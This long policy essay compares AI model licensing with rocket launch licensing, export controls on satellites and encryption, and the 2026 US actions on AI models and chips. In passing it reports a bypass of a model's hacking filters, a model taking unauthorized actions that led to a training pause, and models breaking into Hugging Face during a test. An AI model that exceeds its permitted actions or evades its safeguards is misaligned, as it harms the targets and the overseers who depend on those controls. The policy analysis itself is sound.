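Swarm Technologies, a California startup, built four satellites, each about the size of a sandwich. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' radios, refused permission in December 2017 because radar might lose track of such small objects. Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket over which the FAA had no authority. The company settled with the FCC for $900,000 and accepted closer oversight. Less than a year later, the FCC licensed 150 of its satellites, and in 2021 SpaceX bought the company.

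SpaceX broke the terms of a license on December 9, 2020, when it flew a prototype of its Starship rocket called SN8 in Texas. According to the FAA's model, the shock wave from an explosion in that day's weather could put the public at more risk than permitted. SpaceX asked for a waiver, the FAA refused, and SpaceX launched anyway. The prototype exploded on landing but hurt nobody. The FAA did not fine SpaceX, but it made the company investigate its decision to launch, held up the next flight until February 2021, and began requiring an inspector on site.

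In September 2024, the FAA proposed fining SpaceX a total of $633,009 over two launches the year before. It alleged that the company had used an unapproved control room, skipped a required readiness check and fueled a rocket from an unapproved tank farm. The fines came to less than one percent of the list price of one launch of the larger rocket involved, which was about $97 million. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, threatened to sue the agency for overreach.

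The politics then changed in SpaceX's favor. Musk became an adviser to President Trump in January 2025. Starships broke up over the Caribbean that month and again in March, and airliners had to avoid the debris. The FAA allowed the March flight before the investigation of the January one was complete. In May it raised the number of Starship launches permitted in Texas from 5 to 25 a year. In August Trump ordered the Department of Transportation to speed up or drop environmental reviews and to rewrite the licensing rules so that companies could launch more often. A more flexible rulebook, which sets the safety results companies must achieve and lets them choose their methods, was due to replace the last of the older licenses in March 2026.

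### How well launch licensing has worked

Licensing has changed what launch firms do, mainly by delaying launches. On its first full flight, in April 2023, Starship wrecked its launch pad, and its self-destruct system took about 40 seconds to destroy the rocket. The FAA listed 63 corrective actions, and Starship did not fly again for seven months. For a company in a hurry, a delay like that is a far heavier penalty than any fine the FAA has proposed. SpaceX complained in 2024 that the paperwork for a launch took longer than building the rocket.

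By the mid-2020s no licensed launch had killed or seriously injured a member of the public. Licensing was only part of the reason, because most rockets flew from military ranges that already had strict safety rules. But the law came before serious harm, unlike Parliament's acts on the East India Company. The treaty had already made the government liable, and the companies wanted a clear procedure.

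Little activity has moved abroad to escape American rules. An American company needs a license wherever it launches, so Rocket Lab, which flies mostly from New Zealand, still applies to the FAA. Swarm avoided the licensing system only because it was a customer on a foreign rocket. The government also still has access to launch capability, but it now buys most of its launches from SpaceX, which makes strict enforcement awkward.

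US oversight is weakest between launch and reentry. The Outer Space Treaty requires continuing supervision of private space activities, but the FAA's authority covers only launch and reentry. The FCC and other agencies regulate radios and cameras, but newer activities such as repairing satellites have had no clear regulator.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Trump's order on AI, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created something that looks a little like a launch review but lacks its legal force. It gave agencies 60 days to build two things. One was a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are good enough to count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework in which developers can do three things:

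- ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can secure important systems.

The 30-day period comes before a model's release to selected partners, though news summaries often describe it as a wait before public release, which may come much later. Thirty days is the maximum. A draft from May had allowed up to 90, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump had withdrawn an earlier version because of concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with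 AI Developers* explains.

Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading it as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The two systems differ in almost every respect:

| | Launch license | June 2 order |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Who decides | A civilian safety agency | An intelligence agency |
| Standard | Published, with a number | Classified |
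| Risk covered | Harm to the public from the flight | Hacking ability |
| Time allowed | Up to 180 days | Up to 30 days |
| If the firm goes ahead anyway | It breaks the law | No legal penalty |

A voluntary system can still become hard to refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that if most developers join, courts and customers may come to treat participation as part of normal care, and companies that stay out could face informal pressure. It also notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, and that the public cannot comment on secret criteria. Foreign developers also have reason to hesitate, because they would be giving an unreleased model to an American spy agency.

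The NSA also has its own interest in the models it assesses. It breaks into computers, so early access to a model that can find unknown flaws is valuable to it, and it was already using Claude Mythos Preview when Trump signed the order. The FAA has no comparable use for the rockets it licenses. But few civilian agencies could judge whether a model's hacking skills are rare, and publishing the tests would let developers train their models to pass them.

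### What the government has built since

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was final, but it did not disclose the document or the test measures (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework, which the group Protect Democracy had criticized (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). A week later, the White House still had not published the document (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

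This secrecy prevents people outside the government and the companies from judging whether the order has changed anything. They cannot tell which models the NSA has tested, or whether a developer has delayed a release because of the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, argues that the public should not have to take institutions' word for claims about AI.

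On September 29 Trump signed a second voluntary arrangement with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Musk. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

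The government still relied on some compulsion. Ten days after the June 2 order, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models. A developer that ignored the voluntary tests could therefore still need permission to serve its customers.

### Proposals for a license

Proposals to license AI predate the current models. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable systems and be able to revoke those licenses. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body that September. In 2025 they introduced a bill that would bar developers from deploying the most advanced models without taking part in a Department of Energy testing program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

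In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Later that month Senator Mark Warner planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring safety tests before release (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). In October Senator Maria Cantwell published six principles for governing frontier AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*). She also wants a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

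Some of these proposals fall short of a license. If a developer only has to run tests, it can release a dangerous model once it has done them. A power to block releases is closer to a license, but the government has to act to use it, whereas under a license the firm has to wait for approval. This matters when an agency is short of staff, because a model it has not acted on can be released under a blocking power but not under a license.

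*Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, is the most detailed proposal from inside the industry. It asks for regulation modeled on the FAA. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it found an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects.

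Amodei's comparison is with the FAA's approval of aircraft, which differs from its licensing of rockets. The FAA certifies an aircraft design, and the manufacturer can then build thousands of copies. Releasing a model is similar, since one set of weights serves millions of users. A large training run is more like a rocket launch, a single expensive event that the operator can postpone. Aircraft certification also shows the risk of leaving tests to private parties. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and two crashes of the aircraft in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Amodei's testers would be independent of the developer, which helps, but a regulator would still need to be able to check their work.

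### The arguments for and against

Licensing suits acts that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights. A licensing requirement also applies to all competitors, whereas a firm that waits voluntarily may lose customers to one that does not.

Advocates also argue that companies should not judge their own safety. In September 2026 a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders, citing that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. In the letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), the coalition asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. OpenAI has taken a similar position in principle. In a June report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it said that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules.

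The oldest objection to licensing AI is that regulators know too little. Amodei accepts that this was true in 2023 and 2024, when a law might have required pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic supported only transparency laws. He thinks the evidence is now clear enough. He is right about hacking, since evaluators can count the flaws a model exploits, but the objection is still reasonable for loss of control, because there is no settled way to measure that risk.

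Speed is a more practical difficulty. If the best Chinese models are about 90 days behind, a 180-day review, like the one for rockets, would last twice as long as the American lead. Customers could then download Chinese models as good as the American ones still awaiting approval. Slow licensing of training could also end the American lead in capability, because it would delay the development of new models, whereas slow licensing of releases would not do so by itself, since the developer and the government would still have the unreleased model.

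The objection best supported by recent events is that officials could abuse licensing for political ends. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over contract terms, and the power to refuse a license would give officials much more leverage in such a dispute. They could also favor firms with connections. The FAA's treatment of Starship in 2025 shows how quickly enforcement can soften when an applicant's owner has influence. Amodei would limit the veto to the four risks and add protections against favoritism. Published criteria and a right to appeal in court would also help, but both are hard to reconcile with classified tests.

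A release license would also not cover some of the danger. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any release. To prevent that, a license would have to cover training and internal use, and the government would have to approve experiments before anyone knew their results. An American license also would not bind Chinese developers, whose open models Americans can download.

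### What could replace the casualty number

A licensing office needs a standard for approving or refusing applications. The easiest one to apply is the amount of computing used in training, and California's law already uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models it covers. But an office can use training compute, like the weight of a rocket's fuel, only to decide what to examine, not whether to approve it. Developers also keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

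Expected casualties would be the closest equivalent. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of enabling an attack that killed 10,000 people, the expected deaths would be 0.01, a hundred times the launch limit. The chance would have to fall to one in 100 million to meet the limit. But AI models have nothing like a rocket's flight record from which to estimate such chances. Two honest experts could differ by a factor of a thousand, and the regulator would have no good way to choose between them. An insurance requirement would have the same problem, since insurers need the same probability to set a price.

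Capability tests, such as the simulated attacks that government evaluators already use, rest on better evidence. They show what a model could do for an attacker, but not how likely anyone is to be hurt, because that also depends on who gets access and how well targets defend themselves.

A better template may be the FAA's rule for the system that destroys a stray rocket. On the riskiest flights, the system must have a reliability of 0.999, with 95 percent confidence. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. A developer could run that many attempts to get forbidden help from a model, and a regulator could repeat them. But passing would prove less for a model than for a destruct system, because attackers look for weaknesses and keep changing their methods. Even if each attempt had a 0.001 chance of success, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would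 have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The most workable license would probably combine two of these measures. The regulator would use capability tests to determine which models needed a license, and safeguard tests to determine whether to grant it. It would have to update both sets of tests constantly, and could apply them with confidence to hacking sooner than to loss of control.

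### Anthropic's delays

Without a licensing requirement, an AI developer decides for itself when to pause training. Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 after two incidents, one involving unauthorized actions by its model Claude Mythos 5. It was the second of the leading developers to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

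On November 30 Amodei announced another delay, this time without an incident. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models, meaning how reliably they do what their developer intends. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, which describes six weeks as very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to safety work.

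As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei sees the delay as a small first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself without human guidance.

The delays took effect without a law, and Anthropic accepted a real cost less than two weeks after its shares began trading. No American safety law currently lets a regulator stop a training run before it starts. But Anthropic set the standard, judges whether it has met it, and decides when the wait ends. The delay does not bind OpenAI or Google, and either can use the six weeks to catch up.

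Amodei does not think voluntary delays are enough. In the essay that announced the delay, he asked Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to set speed limits for every frontier developer.

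## Export control of satellites, encryption and AI models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department stopped the release of two Anthropic models with a letter based on export law, although Congress had not yet given any agency the power to stop the release of an AI model. Export control is based on the idea that something leaves the country. Officials can easily check this for a satellite in a crate, but not for encryption software on a website. Checking is harder still for an AI model, because it stays on its developer's servers while people abroad send it questions.

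### How US export control works

The United States keeps two main lists of export-controlled items. The State Department maintains the Munitions List, which covers weapons and other military articles. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains a list of dual-use items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The dual-use list is based mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and each entry has a five-character code. In 4E091, the code that BIS once gave to AI model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, rather than equipment or software.

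Export restrictions depend heavily on which list an item is on. A company needs a license to send a munitions item almost anywhere, including to allies, and the United States does not sell such items to China. It needs a license for a dual-use item only for certain countries, buyers or purposes. The rules for foreign products with American parts also differ. A foreign manufacturer can usually ignore the dual-use rules if controlled American parts make up no more than 25 percent of its product's value. The Munitions List has no such allowance, so a single $50 part can bring a $200 million satellite under American control.

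A company that applies to BIS for a license names the item, the buyer and the intended use. The State, Defense and Energy Departments can review the application. Willfully exporting without a required license can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Under U.S. law, sending a file abroad is an export. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a *deemed export*, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. For example, a chip company in California may need a license before an engineer from China who works in its laboratory can read certain designs. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, and most published information is exempt.

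BIS usually changes its controls by publishing a rule. When it is in a hurry, it can instead send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export now needs a license. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment, and BIS does not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it issued a public rule.

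### Satellites after the Intelsat 708 crash

On February 15, 1996, a new Chinese rocket, the Long March 3B, took off from Xichang carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral. The rocket veered off course within seconds and hit a hillside near a village. China reported six deaths, but some foreign witnesses suspected many more.

Insurers wanted outside experts to check the Chinese explanation of the rocket failure before they would cover more launches. Loral led the review, and engineers from its American competitor Hughes took part. The Chinese had blamed one part of the rocket's guidance system, but the reviewers doubted this and pointed to other possible causes. In May 1996 their draft report reached the Chinese before the State Department had approved it. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit has much in common with a ballistic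 missile, so such advice needed a State Department license. Hughes had also helped the Chinese investigate the failed Apstar 2 launch of January 1995. A Commerce Department official had approved the report from that investigation without the authority to do so.

A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded that Loral and Hughes had made Chinese rockets more reliable and that the lessons could also improve missiles. The companies disputed this, and neither faced criminal charges. Loral settled in 2002 for $20 million, including $6 million spent on its own compliance. Hughes and Boeing, which had since bought the Hughes satellite business, settled in 2003 for $32 million.

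A month after the crash, President Bill Clinton decided to move the last commercial communications satellites from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. Congress reversed this by statute in October 1998, long before the settlements. From March 15, 1999, all satellites and their parts were on the Munitions List, and the president could not remove them. Manufacturers now needed a license even for a detailed technical meeting with a French customer. Bigelow Aerospace, an American company that launched test spacecraft from Russia, had to post guards over an aluminum stand that its lawyer compared to a coffee table.

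American manufacturers then lost market share. By one industry count, their share of worldwide revenue from building satellites fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to about 40 percent in the mid-2000s. A widely quoted figure for commercial satellites alone is a fall from 83 percent before 1999 to 50 percent in 2008. In Europe, Alcatel Space (later Thales Alenia Space) designed satellites to avoid parts on the Munitions List and advertised them as "ITAR-free", after the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations. A Chinese rocket launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, in 2007, and another carried one for the European operator Eutelsat in 2011. Thales Alenia dropped the line in 2013, after it emerged that an American supplier had misclassified some of the parts and that the satellites had not been ITAR-free.

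People in the industry still disagree about how much of the decline the rule caused. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group that wanted the rule changed, put the lost revenue at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009. In a later Commerce Department survey, space companies reported losing a total of $1 billion to $2 billion between 2009 and 2012, at most about a quarter of the association's figure per year. The collapse of the telecommunications boom in 2001 also cut orders sharply, and a weak euro helped European sellers in the rule's first years. In a market of about twenty large satellites a year, a single order shifts a company's share by five percentage points.

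Loral's recovery also suggests that the rule was not the main cause. By about 2010 the company was one of the world's leading sellers of large communications satellites, with the rule unchanged. In 2008 a working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had found that the biggest manufacturers were healthy, and it was more concerned about their smaller suppliers. This is to be expected, since a large firm can pay for a compliance department and a foreign customer can easily replace a firm that makes only valves or solar cells. The rule probably hurt suppliers more than the big manufacturers, and it gave Europeans a reason to design satellites without American parts.

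In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most commercial communications satellites could safely be removed from the Munitions List. Congress returned the decision to the president in January 2013, and in November 2014 most of these satellites moved back to the Commerce Department's list. Military and intelligence satellites stayed on the Munitions List, and the ban on exporting satellites to China or launching them there remained in place.

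### Encryption and *Bernstein v. United States*

Encryption software was on the Munitions List until the end of 1996. The NSA wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so the government generally let companies export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 128-bit key, which Netscape used in its browser for Americans, has about 3 × 10^26 times as many. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from Netscape's export version in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations. In January 1997 a Berkeley student found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

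Some companies bargained with the government. From 1996, foreign buyers of Lotus Notes, an office program, got 64-bit keys, but the NSA could read 24 of those bits and had to guess only the other 40. The rules also depended on the medium. The State Department allowed the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with printed source code, but it refused to let the engineer Philip Karn export the same code on a floppy disk.

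In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, a short encryption program he had written. Officials told him he would need an arms export license, and he sued in 1995. His lawyers argued that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. A rule requiring official approval before speech is a *prior restraint*, the form of censorship that American courts are least willing to allow. The government replied that it was regulating what the code could do, since a person could use the program to encrypt a message without ever reading the code.

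Judge Marilyn Hall Patel sided with Bernstein, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed with her by two votes to one. The panel objected that officials had no clear standards to follow and no firm deadline, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. Its ruling covered source code, which people read, but not the version that a computer runs. The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, so the panel's ruling no longer counted as precedent.

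The government changed the rules before the full court could decide. From January 2000, companies could sell mass-market encryption of any strength to almost every country after a single technical review. Anyone could post encryption source code on the internet if they emailed the government the address. Bernstein's case ended in 2003, after government lawyers said they would not enforce the remaining rules against him. Something similar happened with files for 3-D printing guns. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas recorded the government's argument that a challenge was moot because the State Department no longer regulated the export of such files.

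The encryption rules treated posting code where foreigners could download it as sending it abroad. But nobody can enforce an export license once everyone has a copy, and requiring one for source code may also be unconstitutional. The government therefore came to treat most published code as outside export controls. As a result, a company may need a license to show secret code to one foreigner but usually needs none to publish it to the whole world.

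### The 2025 rule on model weights

The first attempt to control AI models had the same oddity, in that developers who published their weights needed no license, however capable the model. In January 2025, days before President Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

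A control on weights would have stopped a developer from copying its best model to a server in, say, Dubai without permission. It would not have affected ordinary users, who never receive the weights. In May 2025, before developers had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026.

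### The letter of June 12, 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the public with filters to prevent misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 went to a limited group with some of the filters removed. Soon after their release, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's filters. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the White House.

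*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what followed. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House official in charge of AI policy, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the method could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow trick that amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Outsiders cannot tell who was right, because the government has not released its evidence.

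On June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before any foreign person could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

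The shutdown disrupted business customers, and restoring the models only for Americans would also have been complicated. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for every internal tool that sent requests to the models automatically. A sales program used by one foreign employee could in principle have put the company in breach of the order.

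On June 23 an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter that Lutnick sent three days later. In it he allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a license. Anthropic described the partners as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time. On the same day another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

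Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic had added filters that blocked more hacking-related tasks, and that some routine coding requests now went to an older model. Anthropic also promised the government access to future models before release and staff for joint research. It began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious such bypasses are. The government did not say which of these steps had led it to lift the controls.

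### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Lutnick's letter rested on two provisions. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license where an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither clearly covers routine uses, such as a lawyer in Toronto asking a chatbot to check a contract. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose.

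It is harder to say whether anything had been exported, because a user sends text and gets only text back. BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology, and companies across the cloud industry relied on them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

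Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the Commerce Department had no authority to stop foreigners in the United States from using Fable if the model's replies release no technology or source code. Such use is a "deemed export" only if it involves a "release" of one or the other, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Fable users never see the model's weights, design or source code.

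The government would probably reply that giving people access to a model slowly hands over the technology through *distillation*. Someone who asks a model a very large number of questions can train another model on the answers, copying some of the first model's ability without seeing its weights. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. The essay responds that experts can also, with difficulty, work backward from a program's machine-readable code to its source code, yet the existing rules exclude machine-readable code from deemed exports.

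Distillation is a better argument for restricting access than the comparison suggests, because a rival can do it at scale through thousands of accounts and may get much of what it wants. But it justifies limiting accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, especially from China, not cutting off a hospital in Denmark.

Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, which the export rules define as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An answer that explained how to build a controlled hacking tool could meet that definition. This argument avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. Its weakness is that Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, named no controlled item, and applied to answers the models had not yet given. To defend the letter, the government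 would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and the two sides disagreed about that.

Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access, and no court ruled on any of this. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process. As with Bernstein, the government relaxed the restriction before judges could decide whether it was lawful. The government remains free to try again, and officials have said so.

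At a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments and that this one had not gone through such a review. He also said developers now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary testing process in President Trump's June 2 order. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Anthropic had similarly complained in June that the order followed no transparent or fair process.

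### The November 2026 rule on chips and remote computing

The next major rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries and does not restrict models. It has been in force since November 19. China could not buy the best chips, but its companies could legally send their work to a data center in, for example, Malaysia. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the rule closes this loophole. American officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used the loophole.

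A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their top speed, these would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that defined a large model in the 2025 rule. A frontier developer therefore needs far more computing than the limit allows, though a company can run useful models while staying below it.

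Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule deals with obvious ways around it. BIS adds up the computing in data centers that work together over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's computing between two buildings. An operator that starts serving customers covered by the rule after receiving its chips also needs a license. Operators that already served them have 90 days to get one. Online shops and social networks can still rent chips for recommending products and posts.

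Suppliers also need licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that BIS, unusually for an export regulation, attributed the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. In the same document, BIS finally deleted the 2025 rule, including the code for model weights.

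BIS says it concentrates on computing power because Chinese companies cannot train or run advanced models without enough of it, and the US government fears that such models would help China develop weapons and spy. Chips are also much easier to control than models because they are scarce, expensive physical objects that someone has to ship and install. A few hundred large data centers are easier to watch than hundreds of millions of chatbot users.

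The rule is also easier to defend legally. BIS attaches the license to the chips and to how the data center uses them, so it does not have to argue that renting computing time is an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), reads the rule as narrowing the old position on cloud computing without abandoning it.

The two measures also burden different companies. Lutnick's June letter cut off an American developer's customers, most of them harmless, while the November rule mainly burdens chip suppliers, foreign data centers and their Chinese clients. The November rule does not stop a foreign spy from using an American model under a false name, which was closer to what the government feared in June. Even if the chip rule worked perfectly, developers would still have to guard against that with filters and account checks.

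### Results of the three controls

All three controls changed what firms did. American communications satellites stopped flying on Chinese rockets after 1999. Software companies shipped weak encryption abroad for most of the 1990s, and in 2015 researchers found that an attacker could still force many websites to use the old export-grade keys, even with visitors in the United States. Anthropic complied within hours, and Fable 5 refused more requests when it returned. The November rule is too recent to judge, since existing data centers have until February 2027 to get their licenses.

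The satellite rule came after the Chinese had already received the engineers' advice, which was the harm it was supposed to prevent. The rule on rented chips also came late, after Chinese companies had been using data centers abroad for years. The encryption controls were in place before strong encryption became a mass product, and the June letter came before any publicly known attack with Fable 5. Officials can act early with an "is informed" letter because they do not have to prove harm first, but this also makes it easy to act on weak evidence.

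The American government kept the use of its own satellites while it controlled their export, though the controls did some damage to the smaller companies that supplied parts. With encryption, the government wanted to preserve its ability to read other people's messages, but it gradually lost that ability as strong products spread. In June 2026, an order that applied only to foreigners also cut off Mythos 5 for two weeks to American operators of critical infrastructure who used it to find flaws in their own systems. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) argues that such controls also make private companies the gatekeepers of strategic technology, since only they can watch their users and judge what each one intends.

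The amount of activity that moved abroad depended mostly on how soon foreign buyers could find a substitute. Eight years after the 1999 rule, a Chinese rocket launched a European satellite advertised as free of controlled American parts. Foreign encryption was already available in 1999, when a George Washington University survey counted 805 products from 35 countries. The American company RSA had also set up an Australian subsidiary to sell strong encryption from there. No AI developer left the United States over the June letter, and two and a half weeks was too short for customers to rebuild their systems around another supplier. But Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, and keep open-weight models in reserve. Those models are only a few months behind the leading ones, so a customer that Washington cuts off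 for a year would probably switch to one.

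## Licenses, blacklists and lawsuits against cyber-offense vendors

Export controls are harder to apply to spyware than to satellites, because the governments that license cyber-offense vendors often want to use the product themselves. Governments tried licenses first. The United States later added blacklists and limits on its own purchases, and companies sued the vendors that had broken into their products.

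### What the vendors sell, and to whom

A police force or intelligence agency with spyware such as Pegasus can read a phone's contents, follow the owner's movements and switch on the microphone. Encrypted messaging doesn't protect the owner, because the spyware reads the messages on the phone itself.

Spyware is expensive to build because Apple and Google repair every flaw they learn about. Its makers have to keep finding new ones, and few people can do that. A vendor spreads their salaries over many customers, so even small states can afford its product. From 2018 to 2020, NSO's standard price for European governments was about $7 million for access to 15 phones at a time, according to testimony in a lawsuit by WhatsApp. The Atlantic Council's *Surveillance Technology at the Fair* (2021) calls the result a "pay-to-play" market, open to both NATO members and their adversaries.

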